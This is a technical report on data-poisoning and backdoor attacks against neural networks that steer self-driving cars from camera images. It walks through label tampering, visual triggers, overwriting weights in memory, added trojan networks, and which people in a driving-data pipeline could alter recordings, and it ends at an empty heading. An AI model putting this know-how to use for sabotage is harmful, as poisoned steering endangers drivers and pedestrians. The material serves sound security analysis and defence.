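# Training-data attacks on camera-based steering in self-driving vehicles

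## How a car learns to steer from camera images

In camera-based steering, software controls a vehicle's direction using video of the road ahead. In the simplest version, a single neural network (a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights) takes in one camera image and outputs one steering command. Engineers train the network by feeding it recordings of people driving and adjusting the weights until its commands come close to what the drivers did. In data poisoning, an attacker alters these recordings so that the trained network behaves as the attacker wants.

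Poisoning can simply make the steering worse, or it can plant a backdoor, a learned response that stays inactive until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-detection system that misreads lane markings when a traffic cone is in view. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "trojan" for a backdoor.

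Not all self-driving cars learn to steer directly from camera images. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes modular systems, which split the job into recognising objects, predicting their movement, planning a route and controlling the vehicle, from end-to-end systems, in which one model or a group of models makes the final driving decision. In this report, an end-to-end driving model is a single trained network that maps camera images to a driving command or path. The most direct way to train one is behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to reproduce the action the driver took when each image was recorded. For steering, that action is the recorded steering angle, called the steering label.

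Dean Pomerleau steered a vehicle this way in 1989 with ALVINN, a network with 30 hidden units. Most later work copies the design of DAVE-2, a system that Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). NVIDIA later renamed it PilotNet. *Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) calls it the basis of most end-to-end approaches of its time.

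### From a drive to a training pair

In NVIDIA's car, three cameras behind the windshield recorded the road while a computer read the steering angle from the CAN bus, the internal network that carries messages between a car's electronic units. On a gentle right bend, for example, the cameras recorded the curve while the computer read the driver's slight turn of the wheel to the right.

Camera images and steering readings are recorded at different rates. *End-to-end Driving Controls Predictions from Images*, a Stanford student project, used images at 20 frames per second and steering readings that arrived more often, so software had to match each frame with a reading. This matching works only if the clocks agree. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) write in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that a smartphone time-stamped the steering data in their first car. At the start of each run, the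 team held the phone's clock display in front of the cameras so that they could align the images with the steering data. At 20 frames per second, a half-second error pairs every image with the steering angle from ten frames earlier or later.

A public collection of about 63,000 images in sullyfchen's *driving datasets* lists each image in a text file by file name, followed by a steering angle and a time. Anyone who can write to that file can change the angle without altering the image.

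Developers then select which frames to train on. NVIDIA had collected about 72 hours of driving by March 2016. It kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled them at 10 frames per second and raised the share of curves, because a network trained mostly on straight road learns to go straight. Selection can remove most of the frames. *Algorithms of Real-Time Navigation and Control of Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2022) started with 17,592 simulator frames, most with a steering angle of zero, and after balancing had 1,199 images for training and 300 for validation. In a set that small, each frame from a curve strongly affects what the network learns, and an altered frame would too.

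Cropping is the last step in preparing the images. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) cropped frames from 640 × 480 pixels to 640 × 280 and then shrank them to 128 × 128. In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, Du, Guo and Simpson (2019) cropped out the sky for one of their models, leaving 320 × 120 pixels. Early PilotNet patches were 209 × 65 pixels, at a resolution where a full moon would have been two pixels wide. An attacker who wants to plant a visual trigger is limited to what remains in the image after this step.

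### Through the network and back

The cropped frame enters the network as three planes, one for brightness and two for colour (the YUV format). The layer order and filter sizes come from the DAVE-2 paper, and the numbers of filters and units below come from the listing by Chernikova and colleagues.

| Layer | Size | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | fixed, never trained | rescales pixel values |
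| Convolution 1 | 24 filters, 5 × 5, step of 2 | responds to small local patterns |
| Convolution 2 | 36 filters, 5 × 5, step of 2 | combines those patterns |
| Convolution 3 | 48 filters, 5 × 5, step of 2 | combines again, over a wider area |
| Convolution 4 | 64 filters, 3 × 3, step of 1 | refines |
| Convolution 5 | 64 filters, 3 × 3, step of 1 | refines |
| Fully connected 1 to 3 | 100, 50 and 10 units | weigh all features together |
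| Output | 1 number | the steering command |

A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. With a step of 2, it skips every other position, which roughly halves the height and width of the output. The network has about 250,000 weights, a little over half of them in the five convolutions. The designers meant the convolutions to find features and the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but they concede that end-to-end training doesn't clearly separate these roles.

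The "NVIDIA model" that Chernikova and colleagues attacked has 467 million parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as NVIDIA's original network. That total would match a version whose convolutions move one pixel at a time and feed an extra layer of 582 units. Results reported for "the NVIDIA model" may therefore apply to a rather different network.

Predicting a number on a continuous scale, such as an angle, is regression; choosing among left, straight and right would be classification. Suppose the label for the frame is 0.10 and the network's output is 0.04. The usual loss for regression is the squared error, here (0.04 − 0.10)² = 0.0036. Averaged over n frames it becomes the mean squared error, or MSE:

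MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the label and ŷᵢ the prediction. Many papers report its square root, the RMSE, which is in the same unit as the angle.

Training then runs backwards. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and every weight takes a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

w ← w − 2η (ŷ − y) ∂ŷ/∂w

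Here η is the step size. In practice, each step averages over a batch of frames, 32 or 128 in the studies above, and training repeats over the whole dataset many times. Each frame changes the weights in proportion to the gap between prediction and label, (ŷ − y), whether or not the label is correct. A label 0.6 away from the prediction therefore changes the weights ten times as much as one 0.06 away, and adds a hundred times as much to the loss.

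The network gets no instruction beyond the pairs of images and steering angles. NVIDIA never told it what a road edge looks like; it learned to detect road outlines because they helped predict the angle. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) located the image regions that most influence the output: lane markings, parked cars, even bushes along the verge. They then shifted only those regions sideways in 200 test images. The steering command changed almost as much as when they shifted the entire image, and much less when they shifted only the background. These cues are sensible, but the network learned them only from the pairing of images and angles, so changing the pairing can change the cues.

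### Side cameras and mirrored frames

A car trained only to copy human drivers is known to have trouble recovering when it drifts. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of returning to it. Once the car drifts a little, its camera captures images unlike any in the training set, and it keeps drifting.

NVIDIA created the missing examples artificially. The left camera shows roughly what the centre camera would show if the car were further left, so the engineers added its images to the training set, labelled with the steering that would return the car to the right position and heading within two seconds. They did the same with the right camera. To simulate other shifts and all rotations, software warped the nearest camera's image as if everything below the horizon lay on flat ground. The rotations were essential. An early test robot followed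 a path for only a few tens of metres before wandering off, until the team added rotated images with matching corrections.

Hobby versions are cruder. The student project *behavioral cloning* adds 0.25 to the steering angle for every left-camera image and subtracts 0.25 for every right-camera image, on a simulator's scale from −1 to 1. It also mirrors the centre images and reverses the sign of their steering angles, which turns every left bend into a right bend. Du and colleagues used mirroring to remove a bias towards right turns in their data.

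It is unclear whether side cameras, which are part of the standard recipe, are necessary. Du and colleagues found that they did not help one of their models, which had an RMSE of 0.17 compared with about 0.09 for other variants, though it was trained for only 32 passes over the data. A Chalmers thesis, *Imitation learning for vision-based lane keeping*, found that a single front camera seemed to suffice in simulation, but recommended real-vehicle tests before relying on that result.

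Augmentation computes new steering labels from old ones, so one wrong angle can enter training several times: as recorded, with its sign reversed for a mirrored image, and with a correction added for a side camera.

Warping the images also bends poles and trees, because they do not lie flat on the ground. The 2016 paper described these distortions as harmless. Bojarski and colleagues report that by 2019, new versions of NVIDIA's PilotNet were scoring better and better in a simulator built on the same warping while driving less steadily on real roads. The networks had learned to use the distortions, some of them too subtle for people to see, to infer where the human driver had gone. Although nobody planted this pattern, it is fairly direct evidence that a driving network can tie its output to an incidental visual signal, as a backdoor requires.

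### The Udacity recordings

Much of the public research on attacking steering models uses data from Udacity, an online-education company that started an open-source self-driving car project in 2016. One of its public challenges asked entrants to predict the steering angle from images alone. The recordings and several entrants' models are free to download, which largely explains their popularity.

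The dataset is small. Du and colleagues describe five drives lasting 221, 791, 99, 212 and 371 seconds, about 28 minutes in total, with 101,397 training frames and 5,615 test frames. Chernikova and colleagues count 33,608 images, about what one of three cameras would record in that time at 20 frames per second. *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* (2018) reports 404,916 training frames, evidently from a larger release. These differences matter when an attack's budget is given as a percentage of the dataset. For the centre-camera set, 1% is about 336 frames, or 17 seconds of driving.

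Udacity's *Challenges 2 & 3* download page warns that someone accidentally swapped the left and centre cameras in that release. A developer who missed the warning would train on left-camera views labelled with uncorrected centre-camera steering angles, an error that could also serve an attacker. *Deep Steering* (2017) used what it calls a "bug-free subset".

### Units

Studies report steering in at least five ways, and an "error of 0.1" means little until the unit is clear. The steering-wheel angle is what the driver's hands do. Dividing it by the steering gear ratio gives the road-wheel angle, the angle of the front tyres. Autoware, an open-source driving platform, cautions that this ratio may vary with the angle, so the conversion is only as good as the model of the gear. From the road-wheel angle δ and the wheelbase L (the distance between the axles), a standard low-speed approximation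 gives the inverse turning radius:

1/r = tan(δ) / L

DAVE-2 predicts 1/r, where r is the turning radius, because 1/r does not depend on the car's geometry and passes smoothly through zero on a straight road, where r would be infinite. Simulators often use a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is full lock. *Explorations and Lessons Learned in Building an Autonomous Formula SAE Car* (2019) uses 0 to 1.

Here is one gentle bend in all five, for an invented car with a 15:1 gear ratio, a 2.8 m wheelbase and front wheels that turn at most 25°:

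| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| Steering-wheel angle | 30°, or 0.52 radians |
| Road-wheel angle | 2°, or 0.035 radians |
| Inverse turning radius | 0.0125 per metre (radius 80 m) |
| Scale from −1 to 1 | 0.08 |
| Scale from 0 to 1, straight ahead at 0.5 | 0.54 |

Because MSE squares each error, the same physical mistake gives an MSE four times as large on the −1 to 1 scale as on the 0 to 1 scale.

Researchers disagree on the unit of the Udacity steering labels. Du and colleagues say the labels are inverse turning radii. Chernikova and colleagues say they are degrees divided by 25, and Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, also read a label of 1 as 25°. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) treats the labels as steering-wheel angles in radians.

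The steering labels appear to be steering-wheel angles in radians, judging by the lowest one Chernikova and colleagues found, −2.05. If the labels were inverse radii, the car would be turning in a circle with a radius of 49 centimetres, which is too tight for a car. If they were degrees divided by 25, the angle would be 51°, which is possible for a steering wheel but more than the front wheels of an ordinary car can turn. In radians, the steering wheel would be turned 117°, about a third of a turn, which fits the "very tight turns" Du and colleagues mention on one of the drives. The widely used Robot Operating System also stores the steering-wheel angle in radians in its *SteeringReport* message format.

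If the steering values are in radians at the steering wheel, some published effects need rescaling. Chernikova and colleagues show an evasion attack moving a prediction from −4.25° to −2.25°. Such an attack alters the image a trained model receives and leaves its training untouched. After rescaling, the 2° shift becomes 4.6° at the steering wheel, or about 0.3° at the tyres with a 15:1 steering ratio.

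### Two ways to test a steering model

An open-loop test scores the model's predictions on images recorded while a human drove, so the predictions don't affect the next image. A closed-loop test lets the model steer, in a simulator or on a road, so each error changes what the camera records next.

Open-loop scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The Udacity labels have a standard deviation of 0.27, so a model that always predicts "straight ahead" would get an MSE of about 0.07 on them. Chernikova and colleagues report 0.03 for their regression model, which is only a little less than half of that. Good open-loop scores are also weak evidence of safe driving. Ul Haq and colleagues found many safety violations in closed-loop tests that open-loop tests of the same models had missed.

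NVIDIA tested DAVE-2 in closed loop, meaning that the network's steering affected the images it received next. The simulator adjusted recorded video to match the car's simulated position and counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. NVIDIA calculated the percentage of autonomous time by counting each intervention as six seconds of manual driving. On real roads near NVIDIA's New Jersey office, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. At six seconds per intervention, that would be one takeover every five minutes.

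### From an angle to a path

By mid-2020, Bojarski and colleagues write, PilotNet had stopped predicting steering angles. It instead output a trajectory of points ahead of the car, and a separate controller steered along it. They explain that the same steering angle takes different cars along different paths, depending on their dynamics, the road surface and its sideways slope. A single angle also doesn't show where the car will go next, and it is hard to combine with a map or an obstacle detector. On highways, the average distance between human takeovers rose from about 10 km in early versions to about 500 km, though many other things improved over the same years. Other researchers kept direct commands and added to them. *Autonomous Vehicle Control* describes networks that take navigation instructions and predict acceleration as well as steering.

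NVIDIA's account describes one company's research system from six years ago, so it can't establish what the networks in cars on sale in 2026 output. It still gives good reasons to expect a network to output a path when it shares control with other components, and to treat a model that outputs only a steering angle mainly as a convenient test subject.

A path network learns by the same loop of image, label, error and weight update, but its label is 100 points spaced a metre apart instead of one number. The image input is unchanged, and the networks that learned to read warping distortions already predicted paths. Bad labels still cause errors. NVIDIA traced a jitter in PilotNet's predicted path to mislabelled training data, and found that "a few mislabeled critical segments" could cause unexpected failures.

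PilotNet's path labels first came from the recorded motion of the human-driven car and later from lane edges marked by human labellers, so an attacker could no longer corrupt them by falsifying the steering log alone. The car still drove reasonably well when the path jittered, because a heavy vehicle smooths out commands that flip from frame to frame, but it would not smooth out a path that leans the same way in every frame.

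## What counts as training-time manipulation

An attacker can change how a network steers by falsifying the steering log it is trained on, without modifying the network directly. Altering the camera image while the car is moving, or overwriting the network's weights after training, can have much the same result. A defence that stops one of these attacks may miss the others entirely, so it matters which of them count as training-time manipulation.

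### The definition

Sosnin and colleagues give a definition that fits any trained model. For steering, it starts with a clean dataset of N frames, each an image x with its steering label y:

D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)}

A training procedure M turns a dataset into weights, θ = M(D), and f(x, θ) is the angle the trained network outputs for image x. The attacker replaces D with an altered dataset D′. The developer runs the usual procedure on it and gets different weights, θ′ = M(D′). The attacker wants the D′ that makes a chosen score J as high as possible:

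maximise J(θ′), where θ′ = M(D′) and D′ ∈ T(D)

T(D) is the set of all datasets within the attacker's poisoning budget. One kind of budget lets the attacker alter up to n frames, changing each image by at most ε and each label by at most ν:

‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε and |y′ᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ν

The attacker can change only labels when ε = 0 and only images when ν = 0. The second case is a clean-label attack because every label stays correct. In one steering example from Sosnin and colleagues, the attacker can alter 300 labels by at most 0.01 each, which is about 0.6° at the steering wheel if the labels are in radians.

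Other budgets let the attacker replace n frames with anything, or only delete n frames. Even an attacker who can only delete frames can, without adding any wrong labels, bias the network towards going straight by removing mostly curves.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, add the condition that D′ must stay statistically close enough to D to pass the developer's data checks. How much that restricts the attacker depends on which checks the developer runs.

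Sosnin and colleagues hold M fixed, so the order of the frames, the starting weights and the training settings stay the same. They also assume that the attacker knows all of these, which is the worst case for the defender. Their definition excludes tampering with the training code. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines "poisoning" more broadly, as any attack at the training stage, whether the attacker controls data, labels, model parameters or code. It uses "data poisoning" only for attacks that insert or modify training samples.

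In federated learning, vehicles keep their recordings and send model updates to a server that combines them. An attacker who controls a vehicle can send a false update without altering any camera frames. NIST calls this model poisoning, and it counts as training-time manipulation because it changes what the shared model learns.

### Three goals for a steering attack

The score J depends on what the attacker wants. The crudest aim is to make the steering worse everywhere, which means raising the mean squared error over m test frames:

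J_average(θ′) = (1/m) Σ (f(xᵢ, θ′) − yᵢ)²

According to Gupta and Passerone, an untargeted attack usually requires access to more of the data than a targeted one. It is also the easiest kind to catch, because it lowers the model's score on the developer's ordinary tests. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, consider it unlikely that a model damaged this way would reach production.

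A more selective attacker picks a set of scenes C, say left-hand bends at dusk, and tries to push the angle outside a safe range there. If the safe range extends τ to either side of the correct angle, the score is the share of those scenes in which the network leaves it:

J_scenes(θ′) = (1/|C|) Σ 1[ |f(xᵢ, θ′) − yᵢ| > τ ], summed over the scenes in C

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The range need not be symmetric. If oncoming traffic is on the left, for example, the range should allow less error to the left than to the right.

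For a backdoor, the attacker also influences what the camera records later. Write V(xᵢ) for all the versions of image xᵢ that the attacker can bring about while the car is driving, for instance by adding a sticker or a billboard to the scene:

J_trigger(θ′) = (1/m) Σ 1[ some x* in V(xᵢ) gives |f(x*, θ′) − yᵢ| > τ ]

NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. An attacker may need little control of the test data if the trigger occurs naturally, because they only have to wait for it to appear.

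This formula needs two additions before it describes a backdoor. It says nothing about normal driving, so a network that steers badly all the time would score full marks. The attacker must therefore also keep J_average close to its value for the clean network. The other gap is that a network trained on clean data may also fail on some x*. In an experiment on retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues found that small changes to the test image alone pulled the accuracy they could guarantee below 50%, with no poisoning at all. To measure what the poison contributed, one has to subtract what the same trigger does to the clean network:

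effect of the poison = J_trigger(M(D′)) − J_trigger(M(D))

### Why success needs a tolerance in degrees

A classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit is wrong, but a steering network's output almost never equals the label exactly, even without an attack. Without a tolerance τ, the clean network would fail on nearly every frame, and an attack could hardly raise its failure rate.

In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) show that an attack's measured success depends heavily on how success is defined. They trained a network that priced financial options to output 1.5 times the true price in one small region of the inputs. If success had meant any price above the true one, a network trained only on clean data would already have succeeded on 53% of the inputs in that region. They counted only prices between 1.4 and 1.6 times the true value,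 which reduced the clean network's score to 0.4%. After they added 2,000 mislabelled samples to 200,000 clean ones, the network scored 97% on the same measure.

However, the mean squared error on clean inputs rose by about 30%, which a developer might notice. Adding 8,000 correctly labelled samples around the false ones cut the rise to 2.6% and left the success rate at 97%. This was less reliable in a second region, where the same mixture lowered the success rate from 95% to 85% and increased the error on clean inputs. Still, it shows that correctly labelled samples can be part of an attack, so the budget here is all 10,000 samples rather than just the 2,000 with false labels.

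For steering, Costales and colleagues set the tolerance at 30°, or 0.52 radians. They chose it because the model they attacked had a published accuracy above 99% but no stated threshold, and 30° gave a similar accuracy of 98.05%. This tolerance is very generous. The Udacity labels have a standard deviation of 0.27, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, a model that always steered straight ahead would score about 95%.

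The same tolerance of 0.52 radians applied to the attack. The target was 0.8 radians to the right, so any output between 0.28 and 1.32 counted as a success, and 33% of images with the trigger qualified before anyone had tampered with the model. On a straight road, an output of 0.4 would count as accurate steering without the trigger and as a successful attack with it. The accurate and successful ranges don't overlap only when the target and the correct angle are more than 1.04 radians apart, which requires the correct angle to be a left turn of more than 0.24 radians.

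A better tolerance would be based on how far the error moves the car sideways. A car on a circle of radius r drifts from a straight line by roughly s²/2r after s metres. For the hypothetical car in the comparison of units, a 30° error at the steering wheel (a radius of 80 m) moves the car 2.5 m sideways after 20 m. To keep the drift under one metre, the limit in NVIDIA's simulator, the error must stay below 12° if it lasts 20 m and below 3° if it lasts 40 m. No single number of degrees suits every speed, and studies that report a success rate should also report how long the error lasted.

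Continuous outputs also make the defender's search harder. A defender who suspects a backdoor in a ten-class model can test each class as the possible target. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that a regression model has infinitely many possible targets, and that this is one reason defences designed for classifiers fail on it.

### Borderline cases

Four other situations produce wrong steering and are easy to confuse with data poisoning.

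| Case | What changes | When | What could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | training images or labels | before or during training | checks on the data, tests of the trained model |
| Evasion | the image sent to the finished model | while driving | authentication of camera messages, monitoring of inputs |
| Overwritten weights | numbers in the running model's memory | after deployment | comparison with a trusted copy, intrusion detection |
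| Added network | the software around the model | at delivery or in an update | comparison of the installed software with the release |
| Recording fault | training images or labels, by accident | during recording or preparation | checks on the data, tests of the trained model |

### Altering the image while the car drives

Chernikova and colleagues assumed an attacker who has taken over one or more of a car's electronic control units. Messages on the car's internal network carry no proof of who sent them, so the attacker can pose as the camera and send a doctored image. This attack leaves the dataset, training and weights unchanged, so it falls outside the definition of training-time manipulation.

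The attacker knows the model completely and searches for a small change σ to the image that produces a large steering error:

minimise ‖σ‖₂ − c · (f(x + σ, θ) − y)²

The first term is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and c sets how much the attacker values a larger error over a less visible change.

The much-quoted distance of 0.82 comes from a simpler task, in which two models chose between left, straight and right. The team tried to alter each of 300 images so that it would be classified as each of the two wrong directions in turn. For the smaller model, a distance of 0.82 was enough to succeed every time. Spread evenly over the 49,152 values in a 128 × 128 colour image, a change of that size shifts each value by less than one of the 256 brightness steps.

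The larger model, based on NVIDIA's, needed a distance of 121. On the stated pixel scale of 0 to 1, this would change each value by more than half its full range. That is hard to reconcile with the description of the altered images as very similar to the originals, only darker. The figure would make sense on a scale of 0 to 255, but there is no mention of one in the paper.

The team attacked the smaller model's steering-angle predictions on 100 images. Squared error rose by a median factor of 2.4, by a factor of more than 20 on one image in ten, and by a factor of 69 on the worst image. These ratios are large partly because the original errors were so small. No clean image in the test had a squared error above 0.002, while the model's average was 0.03. The highest squared error under attack was 0.014, equivalent to about 7° at the steering wheel if the labels are in radians. One of the paper's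 examples lists 0.05, or 13°, so the figures don't fully agree. All of these attacked predictions would still count as accurate by the 30° standard.

Speed is another limit. Finding each doctored image for the direction task took about 5 seconds on the smaller model and 25 seconds on the larger one, but a camera at 20 frames per second delivers a new image every 0.05 seconds. An attacker would need a much faster method or a change prepared in advance.

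Inspecting the training data or the stored weights can't reveal this attack, because both are clean. The defence has to operate between the camera and the model, or make the model less sensitive to small changes. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list adversarial training (training on doctored images with correct labels) and formal verification as the standard ways to do the latter.

### Overwriting weights in a running model

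Costales and colleagues describe a more borderline case. Their attacker, who can run code on the car's computer with administrator rights, finds the network's weights in memory and overwrites a few of them. The attack does not change the developer's dataset or training run.

The attacker finds the new weight values by poisoning a copy of the model. He takes some driving images, adds a trigger to duplicates of them and changes the duplicates' labels to the target steering angle. He then retrains the copy, changing only a small selection of weights. The poisoned dataset exists only on the attacker's machine. NIST calls control over a model's parameters "model poisoning" and classifies it as a training-time attack, although here the change reaches the victim after training is over.

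The steering experiment used an already trained DAVE-2-type network with 2.1 million weights. The trigger was a 64-pixel pattern in the upper left corner, away from the road, covering 0.64% of the image. The attackers changed ten neighbouring weights in each of the ten layers, at most 100 in total, or about 0.005% of the network. Afterwards, 99.7% of images with the trigger produced a steering angle within 30° of the target. In a separate test that changed 1,000 weights per layer, the attack needed 1% of the training images to reach 99.6%.

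Accuracy on clean images rose from 98.05% to 98.62% because the original network had not finished learning. Retraining it on clean data alone had the same effect. A developer monitoring accuracy on clean images would have seen an improvement.

These results come from an open-loop test with a loose tolerance. They show that a handful of weights can tie a steering output to a pattern, but not where a car would have gone. An attacker would also need a way to get the pattern into the image, which the team did digitally.

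An inspection before delivery would find nothing, because the model is still clean then. Comparing the weights in memory with a trusted copy should expose the change, and restarting the software should remove it, since the attack leaves nothing permanent behind. The team kept the changes small to avoid intrusion detection, which might flag megabytes of new weights arriving over the network. They also evaded STRIP, which detects triggers at run time, but with a model that classifies handwritten digits. STRIP measures a classifier's uncertainty between classes, and a model with a single steering output has no classes.

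### Adding a network beside the controller

In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) trained a controller for a simulated two-wheeled shop robot by behaviour cloning, then added a second, much smaller network without changing the controller's weights. The small network receives the robot's position, heading and destination, and outputs a number m that multiplies both wheel speeds. Normally m stays near 1. In a 20 × 20 cm square around the charging station, it drops to 0, which stops the robot, or in another version jumps to 10, which makes it race forward.

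The extra network behaves like a backdoor, but it arrives through a supplier or a software update, so this attack is not data poisoning. An attacker could also compromise a low-level controller like this one by poisoning its training data.

Because m is continuous, the team again needed a graded measure of success, so they averaged how far m deviated from normal as a share of its full range. The result was 0.90 inside the square and 0.01 outside for the stopping attack, and 0.93 inside and 0.03 outside for the racing attack. Because m ranges from 1 to 10 in the racing version, 0.03 corresponds to an average deviation of about 0.3 in normal operation. If that deviation were spread evenly along the route, the robot would run roughly 30% too fast or too slow. The team describes m as close to 1 until the robot reaches the square, so most of the deviation may occur near the edge of the square.

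The experiment provides little evidence about camera-based steering. The robot had no camera, and it turns by running its wheels at different speeds. Multiplying both speeds by the same number changes how fast it moves but not how tightly it turns. The design would apply to a car if the extra network multiplied the steering angle instead.

Younesi and colleagues argue that auditors would find an explicit malicious rule in the code more easily than a small network that looks harmless. That seems right for auditors who read the code line by line. Comparing the installed software with the developer's release should still reveal the extra network, which has about 4,600 weights, but checking only the main controller's weights would miss it.

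### Poison and honest mistakes

Recording faults are the hardest case because they meet almost all of the definition. If a technician accidentally swaps two camera folders, training produces the same network as if a saboteur had swapped them, and no one can tell from D′, M or θ′ whether the swap was deliberate.

An attacker searches the datasets within the budget for the D′ that does the most harm, while an accidental fault produces D′ by chance. A proof that covers every dataset within the budget therefore also covers accidental faults that stay within it. But a network that tolerates random label errors may still fail when an attacker chooses the errors.

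Faults can also be far larger than any plausible attack. If a driver turns the wheel by 30° over one second while entering a bend, a half-second clock error mislabels those frames by about 15°. The same error affects every bend in the recording, so a guarantee that covers 300 altered frames would not help.

NIST excludes flaws unrelated to adversarial use from its classification. Gupta and Passerone describe drift, the gradual divergence of real-world conditions from the training data, as a non-adversarial threat, but their table of attacks lists it as a way to corrupt a model.

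The data alone may not show whether wrong labels were planted deliberately. Faulty equipment can also produce wrong labels that all coincide with one visual pattern, as a backdoor would. If one car in a fleet had a scratch on its lens and a steering sensor that read two degrees too far right, every frame with the scratch would have a label two degrees too far right, and the network could learn to steer right when it sees a scratch. Better evidence of intent would come from access logs, file histories and the people who handled the recordings.

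In 2024, Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no poisoning incident involving a vehicle, and they reported that people generally assume real failures of vision systems are benign. This is some reason to suspect an ordinary fault before an attack. But it is weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because an untriggered backdoor causes no crash to investigate, and assuming that a failure was benign doesn't show that it was.

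Whether false labels came from an accident or an attack affects what the developer should do next. If a clock error caused them, the developer only needs to correct the labels and repair the recorder. If an attacker planted them, every frame from the same source is suspect, including those with correct labels. Li and colleagues, for example, planted 8,000 correct samples along with 2,000 false ones.

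## Who controls the driving data and what they can change

How many frames an attacker can alter depends on who handles the recordings. A recording passes through a camera, a logger, a network connection, a storage system and often another company before it is used for training. Someone with a billboard can affect what the camera sees but can't edit the recorded steering angles, while someone with write access to the storage can change both the images and the angles.

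### How fleets collect and select recordings

Car fleets now record far more than the 72 hours of driving used to train DAVE-2. EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate full self driving* describes an October 2025 talk by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, about a fleet that produces 500 years (about 4.4 million hours) of driving data every day. Tesla compresses the data and uses automatic rules to pick out rare cases, such as complex intersections and pedestrians who behave unpredictably. EVBase calls these rules "data triggers", but they are unrelated to the triggers in backdoor attacks.

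Another account of the talk, KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025), describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving software as an end-to-end network that directly processes images from several cameras. Both accounts are second-hand, but they indicate that some customer-owned cars already use end-to-end driving from camera images.

Some developers also get recordings from outside sources. In March 2026 the ride-hailing company Uber announced AV Labs, a team that turns real-world driving into training data for companies building autonomous vehicles. In *Accelerating the world's autonomous future*, Guo (2026) argues that rare, messy situations are the main bottleneck for these companies and that Uber's trips can supply examples. Guo says the data is for perception, prediction and planning, so it might affect more than steering.

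Uber planned to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars for this purpose in 2026, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. An outside firm, Roush, retrofits the cars with cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). Uber's partners include Avride, Waymo and WeRide.

LatestLY's *Uber To Equip Millions of Driver Vehicles With Sensor Kits* reports on a larger plan from May, in which Uber would put sensors in its independent drivers' cars. Uber's 25 partner companies would share a library of labelled recordings and could request particular scenes, such as intersections near schools at peak hours. Hardware costs and differing national rules may delay or stop the plan. If it goes ahead, the sensors will be in cars owned by people who work for neither Uber nor the developers, and one altered recording could reach several developers.

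### Access at each stage

Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical access (to the car's surroundings and exposed sensors), remote access (to data in transit) and privileged access (to stored data, software and settings), and don't assume that an attacker has all three. The table below applies these distinctions to steering recordings without added protections such as digitally signed files. It doesn't cover the model updates of federated learning. "Timing" means the pairing of each image with a steering angle.

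| Stage | Who has access | Images | Angles | Timing | Choice of clips | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scene | passers-by, advertisers, other drivers | by changing the scene | only by making the driver steer | no | by staging rare events | where and when cars record |
| Camera | installers, mechanics, the car's owner | yes | no | by delaying the video | no | which part of the image survives cropping |
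| Steering sensor and CAN bus | mechanics, makers of plug-in devices, intruders | no | yes | by delaying messages | no | the unit and sign of the angle |
| Logger | its maker, fleet technicians, intruders | yes | yes | yes | by dropping recordings | the file format |
| Upload | anyone who controls the connection or has a car's credentials | yes | yes | yes | by blocking or adding recordings | the upload format |
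| Storage | administrators, data engineers, the cloud provider | yes | yes | yes | yes | which files will go into training |
| Selection | data engineers, authors of the selection rules | no | no | no | yes | which scenes the network depends on |
| Labelling | labelling staff, contractors, authors of labelling software | rarely | yes, where people mark the path | rarely | by rejecting clips | the labelling instructions |
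| Outside dataset | its publisher, contributors and host | yes | yes | yes | yes | that the developer will use it |
| Simulator | authors of the software, scenes and car models | yes | yes | yes | yes | how the developer mixes simulated and real driving |
| Pretrained weights | their publisher and host | no | no | no | no | which weights later training changes least |

Crude attacks require almost no knowledge of the network. A technician who adds five degrees to every steering angle needs to know only the unit and which direction is positive. Shifting the logger's clock is even easier.

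Knowing how the system works helps an attacker who wants to be precise or avoid detection. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect the networks in autonomous vehicles to be proprietary, so outsiders won't normally see the weights. To calculate the most damaging change to the training data, an outsider would have to train a substitute network and hope the change also works on the real one. An employee might be able to look up the network's design and the rules for cropping and selecting images.

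Gupta and Passerone also include validation and test data among an attacker's possible targets. Someone who can write to both the training and test recordings could plant an error and remove the scenes that would expose it.

### The most plausible attackers

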